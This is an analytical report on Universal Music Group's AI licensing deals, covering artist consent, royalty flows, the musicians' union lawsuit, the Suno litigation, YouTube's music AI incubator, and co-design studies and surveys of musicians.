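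The Udio deal ended a copyright lawsuit. In its announcement, Universal Music Group (2025) promised that the new service would train on "authorized and licensed music", covering both recordings and publishing. The announcement did not mention artists opting in, and a label can authorize the use of a recording without asking the singer. Coverage such as Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026* reports that participation is opt-in, and that artists who take part will earn money both when Udio trains on their work and when users make music from it.

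The term "participating artists" is also unclear, because a label could decide on an artist's behalf to participate. With Spotify, each artist decides. Universal Music Group did not explain the term in its ElevenLabs announcement. The Hook deal gives control to "artists and rights holders", so a label might set some of the permissions itself.

ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Partners with AI-Powered Remix App Hook* (2026) puts UMG's catalog at more than three million recordings and four million compositions. The "more than 3 million tracks" that TechCentral.ie reported in January may therefore have been a real figure for the catalog, not a mix-up with Music Flamingo's training set.

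### The promise in Grainge's memo

UMG's general rule on consent is in Lucian Grainge's October 2025 memo to staff. As Music Business Worldwide quoted it, UMG will not license a model that "uses an artist's voice", or one that "generates new songs which incorporate an artist's existing songs", unless the artist consents. The rule depends on what the model produces, so it treats four uses of "The Fate of Ophelia" quite differently:

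- A fan has an AI version of Taylor Swift's voice sing the song in Spanish. The model uses her voice, so UMG needs her consent.
- A fan puts her chorus over a new drum track. The result incorporates her song, so UMG again needs her consent.
- A generator that learned from the song, among millions of others, produces a new synth-pop track with an invented singer. The track may not "incorporate" anything of Swift's, so the rule might not apply.
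- Music Flamingo describes the song in words. It produces no song and no voice, so the rule does not apply.

What Grainge wrote falls well short of requiring UMG to get consent from every singer whose records help train any model. It would require that if Music Flamingo's analysis of a recording of Swift's voice counted as "using" her voice.

UMG could therefore supply recordings for music discovery without asking the artists, and could let someone train a generator on the resulting descriptions, as long as the generator followed the rule.

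The promise is company policy, which UMG can change, and an artist probably could not enforce it in court without a similar clause in their own contract. It covers artists, not songwriters, so it would not give Swift's co-writers a say in a remix she approved.

### Who has to agree

A typical contract gives the label control of the recordings and broad rights to exploit them, often in formats that did not exist when the artist signed. Successful artists can usually negotiate a veto over particular uses, such as advertisements, samples or remixes. Older contracts rarely mention AI, so whether training counts as another format or needs a new agreement depends on the wording, and two artists on the same label may have different rights.

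Unless an exception such as fair use applies, a developer would normally need these permissions:

| Use of a song | Owner of the recording | Owners of the composition | The artist personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing it for a search tool | Yes | Yes, most clearly if the tool stores or displays lyrics | Only if the contract gives the artist a veto |
| Training a generator on it | Yes | Yes | Depends on the contract |
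| Letting fans remix it | Yes | Yes | Often, under the contract or the label's policy |
| Imitating the singer's voice | Only if the developer copies recordings | Only if the voice sings an existing song | Usually |

Copyright protects recordings of a voice but not the voice itself. Some US states protect voices under other laws, and in 2024 Tennessee extended its protection to AI imitations. Artists generally let their label use their name and picture to sell records, but that permission is much narrower than permission to clone their voice.

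UMG's publishing arm can license only its own share of a song. If the three writers of "The Fate of Ophelia" had three publishers, a remix service would normally want a licence from each. This is partly why Spotify is collecting agreements one at a time. In May it announced a deal with UMG that covers recordings and publishing, and in August it signed the publisher Kobalt. Spotify refers to "participating artists and songwriters", but does not explain what happens if a singer wants to take part and a co-writer refuses.

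Swift owns her new recordings, so UMG can use them only in the ways her contract allows, but most artists don't have the leverage to get such terms.

### How the money could reach a musician

An artist can receive nothing from even a large licence fee. Suppose an AI service pays UMG $10 million for a year, with $4 million as a flat fee for training and $6 million based on how often people use each recording. One singer's recordings account for 0.1% of that use, and the singer's contract sets a 20% royalty.

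The singer's recordings bring in $6,000 of the usage money, and the royalty on that is $1,200. But labels usually pay artists an advance and keep the artists' royalties until the advance is recovered. If UMG still has $50,000 to recover, it credits the $1,200 against that balance and the singer gets no cash.

The flat fee is harder to divide because it is not tied to any particular recording. If UMG splits it in the same proportions, the singer's royalty grows by $800. If the contract entitles the singer only to income from identifiable uses of their recordings, UMG may be able to keep the entire $4 million. A service could in theory divide the fee according to each song's influence on the model, but the available methods produce estimates that differ too much to be a fair basis for payment.

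Settlement money raises the same problem. Udio paid UMG partly for past copying, and UMG could divide this money equally among its artists, in proportion to their streams, or only among artists whose recordings it can show Udio copied. Each rule would favor different artists. Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) reported that UMG's artists would be compensated from both the settlement and the new licences, but the announcement gives no percentages and does not mention unrecovered advances.

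When Taylor Swift signed with UMG in 2018, the company promised her that if it sold its Spotify shares, it would share the proceeds with its artists without deducting unrecovered advances. No comparable promise is public for its AI deals.

### Opt-in at Spotify

Spotify's remix tool is the best available test of whether UMG's artists can refuse in practice. According to Financial Times sources quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026), artists decide for themselves whether to take part, even if their label has already licensed its catalog. Spotify and UMG have been meeting individual artists to persuade them, and today's biggest stars have been harder to sign up than some veteran acts. UMG artist Olivia Rodrigo said she would never use AI in her own music, though she was not asked about this tool.

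If artists are turning down a product that UMG has licensed and is actively promoting, the opt-in is more than a formality. But refusing may still cost them money. Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-chief executive, told investors in September that a fan's remix "increases the share of the streaming pool" that goes to the original artist. If the pool stays the same size, a larger share for one artist means less for the others.

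Suppose two artists each have 50 plays and split a $1,000 pool by plays, so each gets $500. The first artist allows remixes, which get 20 plays, and the second refuses. If Spotify credits those plays to the first artist, that artist has 70 of 120 plays and gets $583. The second artist still has 50 plays but gets $417, which is $83 less than before. The pool would have to grow to $1,200 for the second artist to keep the original $500.

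The money available to artists might grow, because Spotify is considering charging $4 to $5 a month for the tool and describes the income as additional to what artists already earn. Only subscribers who pay for the tool can make remixes, but all Spotify users will be able to play them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal*. Those remixes could take listening time away from artists who stayed out. How much this would reduce their income depends on whether Spotify pays for remix plays from the existing pool or from the new fees, which it has not publicly settled.

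### The musicians' union's case

Opt-in rules do not help session musicians, the players hired to perform on other people's records. In June 2026 their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), sued UMG and Warner in New York. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* reports that the union alleges the labels broke a collective agreement by licensing recordings to two AI companies, Udio and Suno, without paying the musicians involved. UMG has made a deal only with Udio.

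The case depends on Article 21(a) of that agreement, which covers any "new use" of a recording. The traditional example is using an album track in a film. Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, explains that the label must notify the union of a new use and negotiate pay for the players. The AFM argues that training a commercial generator on old recordings is a new use.

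UMG and Warner replied in August that Article 21(a) contains no pay scale for AI, so the amount should be negotiated rather than decided in court, and they asked the judge to dismiss the case. UMG had already told reporters that it wanted to resolve the matter in negotiations, according to Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026), while Warner called the suit disappointing. The missing pay scale is a reasonable argument about how much the labels owe, but a weaker argument that they owe nothing, since the clause provides for negotiated pay.

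The union's complaint about transparency is that the labels made the deals without telling it. The lack of a pay scale hardly excuses this, because a label can notify a union before they agree on a price. UMG has an ordinary commercial reason to keep its terms private, since publishing Udio's price would limit what it could charge the next AI company, but it could still tell the union which recordings it had licensed.

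UMG can cite Grainge's rule and the opt-ins at Udio and Spotify as evidence that artists have a choice. But in the record business "artist" normally means the act named on the cover, so a drummer who played on one track for a flat fee has no say. Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit* reports the union's view that the labels offered no "compensation or credit" for training. Crediting musicians would cost the labels little, though they would need accurate records of who played on each track.

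The union also accuses the labels of hypocrisy. When the labels sued Suno and Udio in 2024, they argued that AI harmed human musicians. But the AFM says that once the labels had licences to sell, they treated session players as entitled to nothing. Houghton writes that labels keep all the proceeds of such deals. That claim conflicts with UMG's promise to pay its artists, and the evidence for it is stronger for session players than for featured acts.

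In mid-September, Judge Edgardo Ramos was still considering the request to dismiss the case. If he rejects it, the union could demand to see the labels' AI contracts and the lists of recordings they supplied.

### Suno, and Warner's different bargain

UMG has not licensed its music to Suno, its main remaining opponent, and the two disagree about what users may do with the songs they generate. UMG favors a "walled garden", in which users cannot download songs or distribute them outside the service. Suno has not accepted this restriction, though Udio has. UMG's Michael Nash indicated in February that the disagreement was a key reason UMG and Suno had not settled, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*.

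Warner took the opposite view in November 2025. It settled its lawsuit against Suno and licensed the company while letting users keep downloading songs, though Suno has since capped monthly downloads. In September 2026 Suno released its v6 models, developed with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe, and retired the older ones. UMG has not changed its position, but its artists earn nothing from Suno in the meantime, and songs downloaded from Suno can still end up on streaming services.

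UMG and Sony are suing Suno in two cases in Massachusetts. The first, from June 2024, covers 560 recordings. In August 2026 the labels added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. In its answer, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), Suno admits that it obtained training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free download program.

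The second suit, filed on September 18, covers 60,202 more recordings. The judge had said that these belonged in a parallel case rather than an amendment to the first, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The maximum statutory damages for these recordings would be about $9 billion, though an award that large is very unlikely. Suno's defences are fair use and copyright misuse, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Copyright misuse is the argument that an owner has used a copyright to gain control the law does not give it.

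*Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the labels also object to v6, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed music. Suno says it trained v6 from scratch without UMG's or Sony's data, using licensed music and records of which of two generated songs users preferred. If Suno's older models generated some of those songs, v6 could have learned indirectly from the recordings used to train those models, which may be what the labels mean. A court would have to decide whether learning this way infringes copyright.

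PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on October 30, Suno asked the judge to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. The motions that could settle the fair use question are due on June 22, 2027. They will probably also address market dilution, the labels' theory that large numbers of AI songs can harm the market for their music even if no single song copies another.

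Sony is the only major label still suing Udio. On December 1 a New York judge ordered Udio to give Sony a sample of its users' prompts and the resulting tracks by December 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). UMG gave up the chance to obtain such evidence in court when it settled, though it may have secured access in the contract.

### What carries over to Nvidia

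UMG's other deals are most useful as a guide to the artist incubator. If the incubator produces a tool that clones voices or lets fans remix songs, UMG's own rule would require it to ask the artists, and the Spotify deal suggests that UMG would let them refuse. The rule would not apply to a tool that suggests chords or cleans up a recording.

These contracts are a poor guide to how UMG would treat music discovery, because all seven partners offer ways to make or change music, and UMG has no public policy on models that only analyze it. The lack of any mention of opt-in in the Nvidia announcement is therefore weak evidence about whether the deal includes it, especially since UMG also left opt-in out of its Udio announcement, even though that deal apparently had it.

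If Hook can manage permissions for individual songs and features under its deal, UMG could do the same for a search index, so it couldn't reasonably call this impractical. Fine-tuning is hard to undo, so UMG would have to ask artists for permission before Nvidia started.

These contracts don't show what Nvidia pays, if anything. If Nvidia paid in computing power, artists' shares would be even harder to work out, because a royalty clause written for licence fees may not cover a discount on chips.

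The two partners also have opposing interests in the Suno case. UMG argues that developers must pay to train on its recordings, while Nvidia argues in its own cases that training is fair use. If Suno wins on fair use, Nvidia would have less reason to pay for recordings it can lawfully obtain elsewhere, and UMG would have less power to insist on conditions for its artists. UMG could still offer what fair use does not provide, such as session notes, accurate credits and access to its artists.

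## What surveys and design studies show about involving musicians

UMG and Nvidia want the musicians in their incubator to help design and test AI tools. A contractual right to refuse a tool doesn't improve it, but small studies suggest that musicians who get an early say can change what developers build. An earlier incubator that YouTube started with UMG in 2023 suggests that musicians have little control over what a company does with the technology afterwards.

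### What the incubator's terms would have to settle

Musicians have much more influence when they help design a tool than when they only test it. A songwriter testing a finished tool can complain that its chord suggestions are dull, while one who helps design it can ask for a different tool. The companies have not explained selection or pay, or said whether members could veto a tool.

The companies also haven't said who would own the results, which include training data as well as software. A guitarist who spends a week at Abbey Road correcting a model's chords, for example, produces useful data and may want a share of whatever Nvidia builds with it, or at least a say in what gets built.

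An incubator's terms also affect how far outsiders can trust what its members say. In June 2026 Suno launched Spark, which offers independent artists grants and support (Sinclair and Nguyen, 2026, *Introducing Spark*). Members must use Suno and host the resulting music there, but they keep the commercial rights, according to Interspace Music's *Suno Launches Spark Incubator for Indie Artists Using AI Music Platform*. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno is paying grants to independent artists* found a clause that forbids members to portray Suno "in a negative light" during the program and afterwards. Praise from Spark's members is therefore poor evidence that Suno's tools are good. UMG and Nvidia may not plan any such clause, but a musician should check the terms before joining their incubator.

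### What became of YouTube's incubator

YouTube launched its Music AI Incubator in August 2023, with UMG as its first partner. Grainge wrote in *An artist-centric approach to AI innovation* that a group of UMG artists, songwriters and producers would experiment with YouTube's tools and "offer feedback". Most of the participants listed in Tubefilter's *YouTube thinks it can take an “artist-centric” approach to AI* (2023) were already well established, including Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, the Brazilian singer Anitta, Ryan Tedder of OneRepublic and the estate of Frank Sinatra. Sound On Sound reported that the composer Max Richter joined because he thought musicians would go unheard if they stayed out of the conversation.

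The first results came that November. YouTube said in *An early look at the possibilities* that the early sessions had led to tools that could turn a hummed tune into a guitar riff or give a pop track a reggaeton feel. It also introduced Dream Track, which produced up to 30 seconds of music in the AI-generated voice of one of nine artists who had agreed to take part, including Charlie Puth and Charli XCX. Only about 100 selected US creators could use it, according to Rolling Stone India's *‘Scary, But Exciting’*.

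By June 2024, YouTube was "not looking to expand Dream Track", and many artists reportedly resisted joining its next experiments even though it was offering big names lump sums, according to Complete Music Update's *YouTube in talks with all three majors* (2024). The Irish Times' *YouTube seeks record label deals for new AI music tools* (2024) reports that more than 200 musicians had signed an open letter that April warning that unchecked AI would start a "race to the bottom". The Sinatra estate also signed, so joining YouTube's incubator evidently did not mean endorsing AI music.

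The tools for musicians lasted longer. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had shared a set of them, the Music AI Sandbox, through the incubator. *Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access* (2025) announced that more US musicians could use them. Users can generate a part, continue an existing clip or change a particular section. The announcement quotes four musicians, and their comments are specific but all broadly favorable, as expected when the developer chooses the quotes. The Range used the feature that continues a clip to get past writer's block, and Adrie admitted to "mixed feelings" about AI.

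But Google also released Lyria, the model family behind the Sandbox, to the general public. In 2026 it added Lyria 3 to its Gemini app. Google's *A new way to express yourself* says the goal "isn't to create a musical masterpiece". Google also gave Dream Track the same model, which generates new voices instead of imitating the participating artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3*. Constantin's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* (2026) reports that by September every Gemini user could generate complete songs with Lyria 3.5. The new model watermarks its output and blocks requests for particular artists' voices, which many musicians would welcome. However, developers who use it through Google's programming interface cannot revise a clip over several prompts, and the Sandbox gives musicians much more control.

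The published accounts describe musicians giving feedback, not approving or stopping products. None of this shows that incubator members asked for a mass-market generator, or that Google needed their help to build one. Musicians outside the program had even less say. A group of independent artists has sued Google, alleging that it trained Lyria 3 on songs they had uploaded to YouTube. *被诉擅用 YouTube 歌曲训练 Lyria 音乐 AI，谷歌拒不承认* (钟, 2026) reports that Google calls the allegation speculation and argues that YouTube's terms would allow such training anyway. Anyone who joins the Nvidia incubator therefore has reason to ask where else Nvidia may use what they help to build.

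### What happens when musicians help with the design

Krol, Llano Rodriguez and Loor Paredes (2025), in *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design*, went further than YouTube appears to have done, and let musicians decide what kind of tool to build. The study had three parts:

1. Five formally trained musicians composed short pieces from prompts such as "A tarantula unexpectedly falls into your lap". They worked with each other or with an AI model that reharmonized what they played. They firmly rejected AI as a collaborator, but liked the idea of a tool that suggests variations on their own music.
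2. Six other musicians tried a prototype. They wanted to control how much the tool changed and what kind of change it made.
3. The researchers built the tool, and six musicians, three of them new to the project, used it in their own homes or studios for two weeks.

The paper gives the total as 13 musicians, though its tables list 14.

The workshops led the researchers to change the technology as well as the settings. They dropped the model used in the workshops because it was hard to control, and replaced it with one that hides some of the notes in a piece and predicts new ones. Hiding more notes makes the result differ more from the original. The user can choose which bars to vary and whether to change the pitch, the rhythm or something else.

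The six people in the trial used the tool for 35 hours in total, or about 25 minutes a day each. They mostly kept only fragments of its output. One guitarist used little of what it produced but got an idea that he "turned into something". Their needs also differed. A classical pianist found the "position" setting confusing, while an electronic producer understood it from working with similar software. A tool designed with a dozen star producers might suit them well but be awkward for everyone else.

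Musicians' views can change once they have used a tool. In the first workshop, a French horn player insisted that writing melodies and chords belonged to musicians, but after the trial he praised a chord progression that he "would never have thought of". He is only one musician, but his response is a reason to let musicians try a tool at home before anyone decides what they want.

The evidence on authorship points towards tools that leave musicians plenty to do. A later evaluation of the same tool, *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* (2025), found that users often considered the finished song their own because of the effort they put into it. One user said they would "genuinely feel bad" about passing off AI work as their own. The study recommends that tools for people who care about authorship should require effort, whereas generating a song from a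 one-sentence prompt requires very little.

Krol and colleagues did not measure whether such tools make music more varied, which is still an open question. A songwriter in their trial wrote that the tool gave her chords she would not associate with her own style and forced her out of her habits. But if thousands of songwriters took suggestions from the same model, they could all leave their old habits and still move towards the same chords. UMG and Nvidia could test this by asking the same musicians to write songs with and without a tool, and comparing how much each set of songs varies. Outside listeners could then rate the songs without knowing which ones were written with the tool.

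Some evidence suggests that early research with users improves a tool. Krol and colleagues describe a 2020 project by Louie and colleagues, who asked novices what was wrong with a music generator, redesigned it and had 21 novices evaluate the new version, which did better than the original. However, novices and professionals want different things, and the groups in all of these studies were tiny. Krol's team recruited through a university and its own contacts, and no participant was older than 45. Pay also affected who took part, because recruitment became harder when the gift cards fell from $80 for the first workshop to $20 for the second and $30 for the trial.

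### What musicians report in surveys

Surveys reach far more people, but most of the recent ones come from organizations with an interest in the answers. *New Survey Reveals How 87% of Artists Really Use AI* (Rowland, 2025) presents a survey by LANDR, the AI music company where Rowland works. Moises, which sells AI tools to musicians, commissioned *Tools, not tricks* (2026) from the research firm Water & Music. Muse Group surveyed users of its own music software for *Real musicians on AI in music* (2026). PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, has the opposite interest, and it used its survey in *More creators now worried about AI music competing with human created music* to call for policies that protect musicians' livelihoods.

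| Survey | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| LANDR (Rowland) | More than 1,200 music makers in several countries | 87% use AI |
| Moises | 1,525 musicians, including 983 with income from music | Of the 983, 26% reported that AI had raised their income, under 4% that it had lowered it, and 56% no change |
| Muse Group | 1,200 US musicians | 78% are open to AI tools, and 70% already use them |
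| PRS for Music | More than 2,600 members | 76% think AI could harm their livelihoods, and 92% want AI companies to be more transparent |

Respondents to the Muse Group survey most often used AI to remove noise and clean up audio, according to The AI Musicpreneur, so the high figures for use don't mean that most musicians generate songs with it. Respondents readily accepted AI for cleanup (70%), practice (68%) and transcription (58%), but strongly resisted tools that write lyrics or finish a song automatically. Krol's musicians also wanted help with their own work.

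Muse Group's survey found that a surprisingly low 41% of respondents reject training AI on other people's work without permission. If respondents were choosing from a list of dealbreakers, as the report's layout suggests, many of the other 59% may also object but have considered something else more important. In the same survey, 81% wanted clearer industry standards. Most respondents were using AI anyway, so using a tool is not good evidence that someone approves of how its developer trained it.

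The income results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the questions were different. PRS members were judging what AI might do to their livelihoods. For Moises, Water & Music told people to think of AI as an industry-wide trend, whether or not they used it, and asked "how has it affected your music-related income in the last 12 months?" A composer could truthfully answer "no change" and still expect AI to harm their livelihood.

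The Moises question is also hard to answer accurately. A producer who finishes more tracks with AI may notice the extra money, but a composer won't know when an ad agency uses a generator instead of calling them. People who had already given up on music were also unlikely to take the survey. The result is some evidence against a sudden collapse in income, but weak evidence that AI is making musicians richer.

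A large share of professionals doesn't make a survey representative, because most musicians aren't professionals with long experience. Sound On Sound, a recording magazine, surveyed almost 1,200 music creators for Sonarworks, which sells an AI vocalist. The magazine was confident that its results were representative because more than 70% of respondents were professionals with over ten years' experience.

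de Rijk and Prey (2026), in *Musicians at work in the platform and AI era*, give a better idea of the majority, and their funding came from the European Research Council and not from a software company. They surveyed 1,198 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea. Of these, 84% released their own music and fewer than 10% had a record contract. More than half had earned less than €1,000 from music in the previous year, or nothing. The researchers recruited through social media advertising and local networks, so these are not precise national figures, but UMG's roster would clearly leave out most such musicians.

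In 27 follow-up interviews, musicians were generally cautious about AI but not alarmed. Many thought it could not replace them because it lacks authenticity and emotion and cannot perform live. A Korean songwriter disagreed and felt there was "no room for me as an artist" if AI could find in a second a sound that takes her months. Young musicians may be especially hard to win over. In the Muse Group survey, 28% of those aged 18 to 24 opposed AI features, the highest share of any age group. An incubator made up of established producers would get little input from young musicians or from those who fear being replaced.

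### Whether better tools can reduce AI slop

UMG and Nvidia call the incubator a "direct antidote" to AI slop. It is plausible that the incubator's own tools won't produce generic music, provided they leave musicians in control. It is much less plausible that the incubator would reduce the number of generic tracks on streaming services, because the people who upload them would have no reason to change how they work.

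If the incubator helped 1,000 artists each release an extra song every week, that would add about 143 tracks a day, far fewer than the nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks that Deezer alone receives daily.

Slop has hardly any listeners, so better songs would not drive it out by attracting them either. Consumers are increasingly uncomfortable with AI in music. The research company Luminate found that net interest fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Uploads kept growing anyway, since fraudsters can make money from tracks that nobody chooses to play. Unlike a better tool for songwriters, detection and payment rules affect that business directly.

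The incubator could add to the problem if the companies turned its work into a one-click generator for the public. They could lower this risk by designing a tool that needs a musician's own recording and several rounds of editing, which would be of little use to someone who wants to upload thousands of tracks.

If the incubator succeeds, it will probably do so by helping musicians with work they already do. Nvidia is likely to develop music AI with or without them, and engineers working alone would have to guess what a songwriter needs. Krol's team changed its plans after two low-budget workshops with 11 people. UMG could offer working studios, proper pay and musicians from almost every genre, and could invite session players and independent artists who have no contract with it. The most convincing sign that members have real influence would be the companies dropping a tool after members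 rejected it.
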